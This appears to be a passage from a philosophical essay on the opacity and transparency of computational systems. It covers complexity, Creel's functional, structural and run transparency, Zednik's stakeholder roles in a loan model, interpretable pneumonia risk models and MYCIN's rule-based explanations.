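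Durán and Formanek's definition can allow for this, because the accountant could treat a justified module as a single step. Humphreys set a similar condition in his 2004 book, which Creel quotes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, that each module must be acceptable "both individually and in combination with others". The requirement about combinations is harder to meet. A thousand modules form 499,500 pairs, and if any module could interfere with any other, checking each on its own would prove very little. The payroll program is transparent because its modules affect each other only through the inputs and outputs their designers documented.

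Creel doubts that dividing a program into steps makes it transparent. Programmers write most modern code in separate functions, and someone who knows what each function does may still not understand how the functions together produce the result. This is a good reason not to equate modularity with transparency, but it doesn't count against the payroll example, where the connections are few and documented.

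### Secrecy, patches and poor engineering

Burrell's 2016 article names three sources of opacity in machine-learning algorithms, two of which can make even a simple system opaque. One is secrecy, as when a company or government keeps its methods to itself. The other is technical illiteracy, since most people can't read code.

Burrell's last source of opacity is a mismatch between how machine learning works, by adjusting a great many numbers at once, and how people reason. A junk-mail filter may add up small contributions from thousands of words, while its user wants a reason like "this is a lottery scam". Complexity contributes a lot to this mismatch, but the mismatch also depends on the style of explanation that people find natural.

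Patched code is another cause of opacity. Scientists build climate models over the years from separate models of the oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation. To make these work together, programmers add what Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg (2010) call kludges, which Creel describes as local fixes with no theoretical motivation. For example, a programmer might stop a cloud model from crashing by capping one of its values at 0.9. The cap takes one line of code and hardly changes any measure of complexity, but a later reader can't find out what the 0.9 represents, because it doesn't represent anything.

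Lenhard and Winsberg also point to modules that interact too much to be tested separately, and to hard-to-change features that later models inherit from earlier ones. They conclude that climate models are "analytically impenetrable", meaning that scientists have not been able to trace a model's successes and failures to particular assumptions, and probably never will be.

Newman (2015), in *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity*, accepts much of this description but blames poor software engineering. He cites a study by Li and colleagues of a large commercial system that went through six releases in 17 years. Defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to fix as defects in a single component, and were six to eight times as likely to survive into the next release. About 80 per cent of these defects were in 20 per cent of the components.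 Newman sees such research as supporting his view that opacity is avoidable.

This is good evidence that design matters, although it comes from one system. Newman's evidence about climate models is weaker. He cites Pipitone and Easterbrook's study of three models as a sign that not all of them are so impenetrable, but that study measured the density of defects. A program could have few known defects and still leave scientists unable to say which assumption made its rainfall forecasts too high.

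Durán and Formanek reply to Newman that good engineering can also hide things. In Creel's example, a programmer uses a ready-made Python function for integration. If the function treats some kinds of data differently from what the programmer expects, it may return a wrong number without warning, and nothing in the programmer's own code will look wrong. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, found coding errors when they ran the same calculation in two standard software packages and compared the results. Other cosmologists had used the packages without knowing about the errors.

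### Speed and the time available

In his 2004 book, Humphreys described some processes as too fast for people to follow in detail. Creel replies that speed can't be what makes them opaque. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but a person can understand it immediately afterwards by reading the code and the log. Slowing a computation down doesn't necessarily help, because a long one, such as the one used to prove the four-colour theorem, would still take too long to check by hand. According to Creel, the size and complexity of the program make checking it impractical.

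Schliesser does include time in his definition, counting a process as opaque if the person responsible for a decision can't inspect its steps "in a timely manner". This doesn't really conflict with Creel's point, because it concerns how much time the person has, not how fast the machine runs. A process that is transparent to an investigator with a month to study a rejected loan application may be opaque to a clerk who has thirty seconds to approve the rejection. The clerk could fail to understand even a slow process in that time.

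### How complexity makes training opaque

Complexity is still a major cause of opacity, and the training of neural networks is probably the best example. Stein and Raidl use "learning opacity" to mean not understanding how a network's weights change during training or the surprising things that happen along the way. One of these is grokking, in which a network that seems only to have memorised its examples suddenly starts to do well on new ones. They trace learning opacity to the three properties of dynamical complexity.

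Training can depend heavily on the width of the range or bell curve from which developers draw a network's random initial weights. Glorot and Bengio found in 2010 that this choice could change a network's error on new examples by up to 12 per cent. In 2015, He and colleagues found a network that learned its task with one way of setting the initial weights but not with another. There are few principles for choosing well, so developers often have to guess.

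Training also involves feedback among the weights. The size of each small shift in a weight depends on the slope of the error, which is how steeply the error rises or falls as that weight changes. This slope also depends on all the other weights, so each weight affects how the others change.

Finally, the result depends on the training data, including their order. Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. Its accuracy on new shapes depended on whether it was first trained on easy ones, such as squares and circles, and on when it was switched to harder ones. Koh and Liang changed a single training image too slightly for people to notice, and the network trained on it classified 16 of 30 test images differently.

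Feedback between weights and sensitivity to their starting values don't always make a network opaque. Both occur in a network with only two weights, a and b, which multiplies its input by both. Suppose training reduces the error (ab − 1)², which is zero when ab = 1. The slope of the error is 2b(ab − 1) for a and 2a(ab − 1) for b, so each weight affects how the other changes. If both start at 0.1, they rise to 1. If both start at −0.1, they fall to −1, and if both start at exactly 0, they never move. Anyone who knows some calculus can still fully understand how this network learns. Feedback and sensitivity cause serious trouble when a network has far too many weights for anyone to do the algebra.

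Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity is not a matter of "lack of access or cognitive limitation". They are convincing about access, since developers have the code, the data and the exact rule for every change, but less convincing about cognitive limitation. They discuss one kind of understanding as the ability to foresee the typical results of a choice without doing the exact calculation, and only someone who can't do the whole calculation in their head needs that ability. They could answer that calculating isn't the same as understanding, as Beisbart's example of Susan shows. If no general principle explains why some starting weights work better than others, someone who could do every calculation would not have one either. Still, what counts as a usable principle depends partly on who has to use it.

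Stein and Raidl are more hopeful about describing training at a coarser level. Ecologists can't track every time a fox hunts a rabbit, but two equations for the population sizes explain why both populations rise and fall in cycles. The equations make the cycles understandable without making the animals' interactions any less complex.

### Is complexity also relative to an observer?

One objection to this argument is that complexity also depends on the observer. A computer has billions of parts if we count transistors, but perhaps a dozen if we count the components a repair shop would replace. The length of the shortest description of something depends on the language used, although changing the language alters the length by no more than a fixed amount. Stein and Raidl note that the many measures of complexity partly reflect the different interests of the sciences that use them.

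Complexity depends on what people choose to count, not on what anyone knows. Once they agree to count transistors, an engineer and a child should get the same number, and a course in circuit design won't change the engineer's count.

The objection works better against definitions of complexity that mention an observer. Some people call a system complex when they find it hard to describe or predict. In that sense, complexity is very close to opacity, and the first premise is false. But this is mostly a disagreement about words, since having many parts would still be different from being hard for someone to understand.

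### Opacity that does not come from a person's limits

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, challenges the second premise. He argues that most accounts attribute opacity to people's lack of skill, failure to follow good practice or limited minds. In his view, some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from anyone's limitations nor changes when those limitations do, so they cannot explain it. He calls such cases agent-neutral or agent-independent.

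Whether a program is opaque depends on what someone is trying to find out and how, even when it has too many paths to test. A program with 300 yes-or-no branches can have up to 2³⁰⁰ paths, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No physically possible being or machine could test them all, so the limit doesn't seem to be a specifically human weakness. If the branches don't affect each other, a tester can check both sides of each one separately, which takes only 600 tests. If they do, a mathematical proof might still cover every path at once. Without a proof or a helpful structure, the program's behaviour would be opaque to every finite agent, but that opacity would still be a relation between the program and agents of a certain kind.

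Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, draw a related distinction between fundamental opacity and contingent kinds that people might overcome. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined the demon in the title as an intellect that knows the state of every particle and can calculate the entire future from it. The demon is a useful test of Alvarado's claim. If a process is deterministic and the demon knows its state, the demon could presumably follow every step, however complex the process is, so the 2³⁰⁰ paths would not stop it.

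Lost information may be a better case for Alvarado. Cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and Creel mentions hardware that can detect and repair such flips. Without it, a flipped bit may corrupt the data and leave no record. Greater intelligence or a better memory wouldn't help an analyst who later sees a strange reading find its cause, and the program may be very simple. Even here, though, the opacity depends on a person's access to the event, because an engineer who had logged the bit as it flipped would know exactly what happened.

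## Transparency depends on what the person already knows

An engineer who logged a flipped bit and an analyst who sees only the strange reading are dealing with the same program, but the engineer knows something about it that the analyst doesn't. Creel sorts what people can know about a program into three forms of transparency:

- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm the system carries out, meaning the general rules by which it turns inputs into outputs.
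- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code realises that algorithm.
- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened in one particular run, on particular hardware and with particular data.

Suppose a school has a program that calculates the average exam mark. A teacher who knows that it adds up the marks and divides by the number of pupils has functional transparency. A programmer who knows which lines of code count the pupils, and how those lines work with the rest, has structural transparency as well. Both may be unaware that on Tuesday somebody gave the program a file that listed one class twice. A technician could find this out from Tuesday's log without knowing what the program calculates.

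Creel focuses on opacity that troubles skilled people. She sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or by users' inability to follow an explanation, so her list covers what there is to know about a program and leaves open who can know it.

### Having one form without the others

Creel argues that a person can have any of the three forms of transparency without the other two. The cosmologists who relied on faulty software packages, for instance, knew what the packages were supposed to calculate but not how the code calculated it.

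A person who has both functional and structural transparency may still miss a serious fault. Some courts use programs that score how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and these scores often depend on the number of previous arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same crimes, the scores will be biased. A defence lawyer could study the algorithm and the code for weeks without finding this bias, because it comes from how the data were produced, which Creel counts as a matter of run transparency.

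Google researchers gained some run transparency about an image classifier without the other two forms. To find out what made it label a picture "dumbbell", they started from random noise, made small random changes, and kept the ones that the network scored as more like a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with forearms and biceps attached. The researchers suspected that none of the training photographs showed a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They had learned something about the training data, but they still couldn't easily tell which of the network's units to alter. According to Creel, researchers in this position usually retrain the network, perhaps with added pictures of dumbbells on their own.

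The remaining case, structural transparency without functional transparency, is less convincing. Creel describes genetic programming, in which small programs compete at a task and the computer makes new ones by swapping and randomly changing parts of the winners. A programmer can read every line of the final program without being able to say what its algorithm is. But Creel also says that structural transparency requires understanding how the code brings about the result, not just reading it. It is hard to see how anyone could know how a program realises an algorithm without knowing which algorithm it is. The example does show that people can follow each step of a program without understanding the whole.

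Different forms of transparency are useful to different people. Creel discusses LIME, a method that explains a single decision of an opaque system by fitting a much simpler model to the system's behaviour in similar cases. For a medical diagnosis, it might report that sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue pointed to flu. Doctors can compare this list with their own reasoning, whereas a trace of thousands of calculations would be useless to them. The list may also alert the people who maintain the system to an odd correlation, but it doesn't help them much to find and fix the cause, because the system never used the list to reach its diagnosis.

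### Marr's levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed in 1982 that a full explanation of an information-processing system has three levels. One of his examples was a supermarket cash register.

The *computational* level covers what the system does and why. A cash register adds up prices, and addition is the right operation because, for instance, customers should pay the same total whether they bring their goods in one pile or two. The *algorithmic* level covers how the system does this, perhaps by adding digits from right to left and carrying. The *implementational* level covers where in the machine it happens, such as in toothed wheels or electronic circuits.

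Creel compares functional transparency to knowledge of Marr's algorithmic level, and run transparency to knowledge of his implementational level. Structural transparency has no matching level, presumably because code comes between the algorithm and the hardware. Creel's list leaves out Marr's question of why the system does what it does, although run transparency covers part of it by including how people collected the data. This omission matters because someone could know a loan program's algorithm, code and complete log without knowing whether a high score has anything to do with failing to repay a loan.

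### Six people and one loan system

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses Marr's levels to work out what different people need to know about the same system. He describes an epistemically relevant element as one that a person knows and can cite to explain another element or the output. Taken literally, this definition would make opacity impossible, since no one could fail to know a relevant element. He presumably means an element that the person could cite if they knew it.

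Zednik's example is a program that learns from previous borrowers' records and estimates the risk of lending to a new applicant. He takes six roles from earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues and matches them with questions:

| Role | Person in the example | Main question | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller who enters the data | What does the system do? | Which inputs to enter, in what format, and which output to pass on |
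| Executor | Back-office employee who decides on the loan | Why does it do this? | How much financial risk a score stands for |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Why? | Which facts, such as a low income, led to the decision |
| Data-subject | Previous borrower whose records the developers used in training | Why? | Which personal information the system contains |
| Creator | Software or hardware engineer | How does it work, and where? | The variables and categories between input and output, and sometimes their physical location |
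| Examiner | Regulator or lawyer | Why, and sometimes how? | Whether the system treats, say, a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk |

The teller needs to know little more than how to enter the data correctly. If the program expects a date of birth as YYYYMMDD and the teller enters DDMMYYYY, the output will be meaningless. The back-office employee has to know that a score of 0.794 means a fairly high risk.

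In Zednik's sense of "why", someone who asks why the system gives an output wants to connect that output with something in the world, such as the tendency of people with low incomes to miss payments. He concludes that for several of the six roles, making a system transparent means "looking out" at its environment rather than looking inside it.

Engineers do have to examine the system's internal workings, though a list of weights would rarely help them. Zednik imagines that the system has learned categories that roughly match character traits. It might classify an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy, even though a bank employee would see nothing unusual about them. An engineer who wants to change how the system treats such applicants has to find this category first. The location of data matters less often, but investigators may need to know it to extract data from a wrecked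 self-driving car. Applicants may also want to know which country a company stores their data in, because the laws differ.

The same explanation can help people in different roles. A heatmap shows which parts of an input contributed most to the output. If a risk score looks too high, a teller could use a heatmap to see that a badly formatted date of birth is a more likely cause than a misspelled surname. An engineer could use the same heatmap to find inputs the system doesn't need, and an examiner could use it to check whether the system relies on something it shouldn't.

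This framework is useful mainly because it requires people to specify who needs to know what. Zednik suggests that there are "many Black Box Problems". Two of his claims are doubtful, though. He argues that applicants should ask why and not how, partly because the data structures belong to the company. But the company's ownership doesn't show that applicants never need to know how the system works, and someone who suspects a calculation error would need to. He also calls the system suitably transparent to a teller who knows its inputs and outputs. Such a teller can do the job but has no intellectual oversight, because they couldn't judge whether a particular score is reasonable.

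Zednik says in a footnote that he leaves out differences between people in the same role. A lawyer and a statistician examining the loan system for a regulator have the same task but would probably notice different things.

### What a clinician and an engineer see in the same model

A well-known medical case shows how much transparency depends on a person's prior knowledge. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

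Pneumonia patients with asthma did survive more often than other patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admissions might have sent these patients home.

The project's neural networks were more accurate than the rules and had almost certainly picked up the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it but couldn't tell what else might need correcting. If pregnant women also received prompt treatment, for example, a network might treat pregnancy as a sign of safety. They instead chose logistic regression, an older statistical method with one readable weight for each feature.

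Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a *generalized additive model*. If p is the probability of death and x₁ to xₖ are the patient's features, the basic form of the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Each function f is a curve that people can look at, such as the curve of risk against age. The model adds the scores from all the curves to β₀. Each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, which would raise a risk of 10 per cent to about 23 per cent. The full version also had ten terms for pairs of features, making 56 terms in all. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods tested on these data, and it again gave asthma a negative score.

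A clinician can see things in these curves that an engineer without medical training would probably miss:

- The scores for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain are also negative. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as for asthma, since these patients may get earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s project had not noticed either problem.
- Risk rises with blood urea nitrogen, a measure from a blood test. This makes sense because levels above 30 may indicate kidney damage, heart failure or internal bleeding.
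- Among cancer patients, the youngest have the highest risk. A likely reason is that their cancers began in childhood and doctors had not cured them by the age of 18.

An engineer is more likely to notice how the data and the method shaped the curves:

- Most patients have a blood urea nitrogen level of 0. Nobody's level was really 0. The hospitals had entered a zero when staff didn't measure the level or assumed that it was normal.
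- The curve for heart rate is flat between 40 and 120 because the data contain no heart rates in that range. Again, the hospitals had coded them as 0.
- Risk seems to fall after the age of 100. There are very few patients that old and the error bars are wide, so the fall is probably an accident of the sample.

Most engineers would also find the asthma rule odd, so it isn't the best example of a difference between the two experts. But the clinician is better able to explain it, because he or she knows how hospitals treat asthmatic patients, which the curve doesn't show. Caruana and colleagues say that the model isn't causal and that human experts have to infer the causes.

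Sometimes neither expert can explain a pattern in a model. The pneumonia model's predicted likelihood of death jumps at about the age of 86, rising by 4.89 per cent between 86 and 87 according to *GAM Changer* (2021). Doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realising it, or the jump might be an artefact of the model. The paper also reports the same pattern in two less readable models trained on the same data. That counts a little against an artefact of one method, although all three models are built from decision trees. Finding the true effect of age would take further experiments.

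### Correcting the model together

An expert who finds a fault in one of these curves can change the curve. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes two ways to change how the model handles asthma. A domain expert can set the weight for asthma to zero, or developers can add a feature for the care that patients received and retrain the model, which would then probably show that asthma on its own raises the risk. The first method needs little more than medical knowledge, but the second also needs someone who can find the extra data and retrain the model.

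*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces an editing tool for such models and describes a physician using it on a video call with three other researchers. The model, trained on records of 26,564 children, predicted who should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its risk curve peaked at a body temperature of about 96°F. The physician knew of no physiological reason why 96°F should be more dangerous than 95°F, so they smoothed out the peak. Risk was also lowest at about five breaths a minute below the supposed normal rate, which looked odd but fits the fact that healthy adults breathe more slowly than the official range suggests.

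Explaining a small dip in risk between 103 and 104°F took knowledge of both the model's target and clinical practice. The target was whether a child had received treatment for sepsis, not whether the child had the disease. Doctors may have waited to see whether medicine brought the fever down, so that sepsis treatment began too late to be counted. If so, the dip reflects what the doctors did and doesn't mean that these children were healthier. The physician flattened the dip, and said of such edits that removing unpredictable behaviour from a model "to my mind is deeply safer".

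A physician can't tell from clinical knowledge alone what else an edit will change. For example, correcting the curve for elderly patients affects more women than men, because women live longer. Wang and colleagues' tool therefore recalculates the model's accuracy for different groups after every edit and shows which other features the affected patients have in common.

Experts can also be wrong. In the pneumonia project, doctors had carefully divided age and other measurements into ranges that made clinical sense. When Caruana and colleagues trained their model on these ranges instead of the raw numbers, it was slightly less accurate. A physician who smooths every strange-looking curve in the model might remove a real effect that doctors can't yet explain.

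### Knowledge, purpose and human nature

Whether a system is transparent to someone can depend on that person's knowledge, purpose or nature. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, illustrates all three.

For one patient, the model gave a probability of about 93 per cent, and the six features that contributed most were drugs, including etoposide, mesna and doxorubicin. A cancer specialist can tell from the list that this patient is receiving aggressive chemotherapy and may not be responding well, but most other people would not recognise the names. Burrell's "technical illiteracy" is the same kind of problem, with code in place of drugs. It can be solved by teaching people the background knowledge or by translating the explanation for them.

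*Purpose.* The list helps a doctor who wants to know why this patient is at risk. It would hardly help an auditor who wants to know whether the model is less accurate for women than for men. Learning all about chemotherapy would not help the auditor either, because that question requires different information.

The model has more than 4,000 terms. Anyone can look at the curve for one term, but nobody can keep all of them in mind, whatever their training or purpose. Caruana and colleagues deal with this by sorting the terms for each patient and looking at those that matter most, usually fewer than 100. This makes single predictions easier to understand, but it doesn't give anyone a view of the whole model.

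Greif makes a similar distinction in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. Opacity depends partly on what each person knows and wants from a model, and partly on more general limits to how much information, and what kind, a population of agents can process. Greif finds that philosophers differ in whose limits they consider. Humphreys allowed for science that AI systems could follow and humans couldn't, Beisbart considers only humans, and Zednik looks at people in particular roles.

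Opacity can depend on a person's training or on limits that all humans share, such as memory, and the two are easy to confuse. Training removes some opacity, but it may not remove all of it. A company can't use the limits of human memory to excuse giving applicants an explanation full of jargon.

### Does transparency belong to systems or to people?

Greif asks whether opacity belongs to AI systems or to the situation of the people who deal with them, and observes that the main philosophical accounts treat it as a matter of what people know. People often call a model transparent, however, as if transparency were a property of the model like its size.

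The pneumonia case supports a view between these two, in which transparency depends on both the system and the person. The same researchers could find the asthma problem in readable rules but could not search a neural network for similar problems. A clinician and an engineer can also notice different things in the same heart-rate curve. This fits the idea that opacity is a relation between a process and a person, so developers can improve transparency by changing the model or by teaching the people who use it.

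Greif gives another reason not to look for transparency in the computation alone. An algorithm's steps are precise and simple, but they don't make a computer model transparent, because the same few basic operations can model almost anything. In a physical model, such as a scale model of a bridge, the builder chooses each part because it resembles part of the real thing. A single multiplication doesn't resemble anything in particular and could belong to a model of the climate or of a loan. People can connect a computer model with the world only by interpreting its output or its larger structures.

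Greif also uses Florian Boge's distinction between not knowing how a model operates and not knowing what it represents. Someone who knows how a model works inside may still not understand how it relates to the world. For example, an engineer who has never heard about the intensive-care admissions can calculate exactly how much asthma lowers the score but doesn't know that the number mostly represents good treatment.

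### Grading opacity by who is shut out

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, also treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and grades it by who lacks the knowledge:

- **Shallow opacity** affects the people who use a system or are subject to its decisions. A bank may tell a customer that "the system has decided" to refuse a credit card, although the bank could find out the reasons if it wanted to.
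- **Standard opacity** affects the experts as well. Müller has machine learning in mind, where the programmers can't explain the patterns that a network has found.
- **Deep opacity** affects everyone, because even the best expert could not possibly know the answer.

Müller ties all of these to justification. A customer who asks why the bank refused the card wants a reason that could justify the refusal, not just its cause. With shallow opacity, someone knows this reason and withholds it, so the problem is power. Müller is less clear about standard opacity. He suggests in one place that experts may be unable to overcome it even after research, and in another that they may be able to.

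His example of deep opacity concerns data and privacy. Suppose a hospital wants to publish patient records without names and asks an analyst whether anyone could ever identify the patients. The analyst can test existing methods, but can't test methods that people may invent later or know what other data people will combine with the records. Researchers have repeatedly identified people in databases that the owners had thought safe to publish. This limit on knowledge is real, but it depends on the question, since the same analyst might be able to explain every step of the program that produced the records.

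The grades work well for the credit card but less well for the pneumonia model, because they put people on a single scale with experts above users. A doctor who uses the pneumonia model knows less than the engineer about how it works, but is more likely to recognise that its score for chest pain is dangerous.

### Is relevance a matter of arbitrary interests?

Beisbart objects that if relevance depended on a person's purpose, a system would be transparent to anyone who took no interest in it. He writes that opacity would become "a matter of arbitrary interests". For example, a bank manager who doesn't care whether the loan system discriminates would have less to find out, so the system would be more transparent to the manager than to a conscientious colleague with the same knowledge.

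One reply is that a person's interests determine only which question they ask. Whether the system treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk is a fact about the system, and so is what someone would need to know to find out. The manager who doesn't care about the answer is as ignorant of it as anyone else who hasn't looked.

This doesn't settle which questions a person ought to ask. Beisbart judges relevance by the primary goal of the method. Scientists may run a climate simulation to advise a government or to improve their model, but in each case the immediate goal is to learn how the modelled climate develops. The relevant knowledge is then whatever explains that outcome, regardless of the scientists' further aims. This approach suits simulations quite well, but it is harder to apply to the loan system, where the bank's immediate goal is a risk score but an examiner has good reason to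 ask about discrimination.

Zednik's role-based account handles this case better. The examiner has to know about birthplaces, interesting or not, because checking for discrimination is part of the job. The account's weakness is that it depends on how the job is defined. A bank could say that its back-office staff only need to know which scores count as high, and on Zednik's account the system would then be transparent to them. To prevent this, duties would have to follow from the decisions people are responsible for. An employee who can refuse a loan should be able to tell when a score is unreasonable, even if the job description doesn't mention it.

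### When only an expert understands it

Defining transparency relative to what a person knows might also give developers an easy excuse. A company could call its system transparent because its chief engineer understands it.

But if transparency is relative, one person's understanding of a system doesn't show that anyone else understands it. A system can be transparent to its chief engineer while applicants who can't get an explanation still face what Müller calls shallow opacity. The bank employee who relies on the score may be no better off. A company's claim that its system is transparent is therefore incomplete unless the company says to whom.

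When people speak of transparency without saying to whom, we can sensibly take them to mean transparency to the average scientist, which is Beisbart's standard. Beisbart doesn't specify what average ability is because he thinks computer simulations are opaque on any reasonable reading of it.

A single average isn't enough for the pneumonia model, though, because the average data scientist may struggle with something the average doctor finds obvious. It would be better to apply the standard to each role separately and ask whether an average competent doctor, loan officer or examiner could understand what they need to know for their work. This also answers the charge of arbitrariness, because an unusually incurious or gifted employee wouldn't affect the result.

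An expert's understanding can still help other people. Zednik suggests that some systems may be explainable only with very sophisticated methods, and that an expert witness in court could then protect the rights of someone who can't follow the explanation. The system would remain opaque to that person, but he or she would have a reason to accept the expert's word. That reason is much weaker if the only expert works for the company that built the system.

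Sometimes the necessary knowledge is divided between people. A hospital may employ a doctor who knows how it treats asthma and an engineer who knows that the model gives asthma a negative score. If the two never talk, nobody at the hospital knows that the model is dangerous. On the video call that Wang and colleagues describe, the physician discussed every edit with the other researchers before making it.

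A standard of average competence also has to allow for some preparation. Beisbart deliberately excludes scientists who have learned to understand a simulation by running it many times. Most workplaces don't need to be that strict, since a hospital, for example, can train its doctors before they use a model. If an average doctor can follow the curves after an afternoon's training, it is reasonable to call the model transparent to doctors. If understanding the model takes months of research on individual neurons, as it did for Cammarata, the model may be transparent to that researcher but is still opaque to the doctor.

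## What can and cannot be understood in rule-based systems

Rule-based systems ought to be easy to make transparent to doctors, because doctors can help write the rules in their own vocabulary. The best-known example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to a narrow range of problems, and its developers made explanation a goal early on. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives one reason, which is that physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do with a program's advice, so they must understand why the advice is appropriate. The group later surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were the most important requirement for such a system.

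### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives this example of a rule: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a laboratory dye test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a *certainty factor*, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

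MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To find out which organism was causing a patient's meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, it collected the rules that drew conclusions about this. It then made each condition in those rules a new goal, which it tried to resolve by applying more rules or asking the physician.

Several rules could support the same conclusion. MYCIN combined two positive certainty factors, a and b, with the formula

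a + b(1 − a)

Suppose one rule supports *E. coli* at 0.4 because the patient takes steroids, and another supports it at 0.75 because of a low white blood cell count. The combined figure is 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 0.85.

Anyone can check this arithmetic, but interpreting the numbers is harder. William Clancey, a computer scientist on the project, reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the certainty factors in causal rules generally combined how probable a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment, so a physician who sees 0.4 can't tell how much of it reflects probability.

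### Asking MYCIN why

Physicians could type WHY instead of answering one of MYCIN's questions. In a consultation that Clancey reproduces, the program asked whether a patient called J. Smith was a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The physician typed WHY three times, and MYCIN displayed a different rule each time:

1. Rule 343: if the patient is not a compromised host, the patient is definitely not immunosuppressed.
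2. Rule 395: if the patient is not immunosuppressed, the patient has definitely not received corticosteroids.
3. Rule 543: if the infection is meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence, the meningitis is bacterial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

MYCIN also showed that it had already established the first three conditions of Rule 543. The physician then answered no, and MYCIN concluded that J. Smith had not received steroids, so Rule 543 did not apply.

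This is far more than anyone could learn by reading a neural network's weights. The physician can see how the question bears on the diagnosis and can object to any step in the reasoning. For example, it seems risky to infer which drugs a patient has taken from one answer about a rather vague term, when the program could have asked about the drugs directly.

But MYCIN's replies didn't explain what steroids have to do with *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune response, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection, but MYCIN had no record of this. Its programmers had made WHY display the rule that needed the information and the goal that the rule served. Randall Davis, who developed this feature, pointed out in 1976 that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer any other kind of "why". The feature had started as a debugging command that displayed the current rule in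 Lisp code, and the team later added a translation into English.

### What students could not learn from the rules

Clancey built a tutoring program called GUIDON to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The rules came from experts, so he expected students to find them understandable and useful. He was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help them.

One of MYCIN's rules was that patients under 8 should not receive the antibiotic tetracycline. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct. The reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could prescribe correctly without this information, but a doctor who has it also knows when to break the rule. Discoloured teeth may be acceptable if the infection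 might kill the child.

Knowing the reasons for a rule also helps in cases that nobody foresaw. A fungal meningitis that people normally caught by travelling to California's San Joaquin Valley once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area, because unusual winds had carried the organisms there. Clancey argues that a human expert can make sense of this by using knowledge of how the disease spreads, which MYCIN's rules did not contain.

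It isn't obvious how much of the reason a rule should include. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could go on to describe how the drug binds to bone, and then the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey observes that people are usually satisfied once an explanation reaches something they already know, such as the idea that a drug with bad side effects is best avoided. So a justification that is enough for a doctor might be useless to someone without medical training.

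The order of a rule's conditions could also mislead a reader. Rule 535 applies if the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17 and the patient is an alcoholic. The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no logical difference, but it determined which goal MYCIN pursued first. The rule's writers put age before alcoholism so that the program wouldn't ask whether a child drinks. Age is not evidence about the bacteria here, but the rule lists it in the same way as the conditions that are, so a student could easily conclude that being over 17 is a risk factor.

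The earlier conditions were there to make MYCIN establish, in order, that there was an infection, that it was meningitis, and that it was bacterial, before it considered particular bacteria. This is a sensible plan for a diagnosis, but it wasn't written down anywhere in the program. Clancey worked it out by drawing diagrams of how the rules depended on one another.

MYCIN tried rules in an order that had no medical rationale, so a student could not have found a diagnostic strategy in it. For each goal, it went through the relevant rules by number, and the numbers reflected when people had entered them. It tried the alcoholism rule (535) before the steroid rule (543) only because of their numbers. In one consultation, it asked in turn about brain surgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, hospital infection, two throat and ear conditions, removal of the spleen, and burns.

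### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey concluded that a rule is only one of four kinds of knowledge that someone needs to explain a diagnosis. For the steroids rule, they are:

| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | Example | Did MYCIN record it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The plan for ordering goals and questions | Consider factors that widen the range of possible causes | Only implicitly, in the order of conditions |
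| Structure | Categories that connect the plan to medical facts | Unusual causes of bacterial meningitis | Only implicitly |
| Inference rule | The link from evidence to conclusion | Steroids suggest *E. coli* and similar bacteria | Yes |
| Support | The reason the link holds | Steroids weaken the immune response | No |

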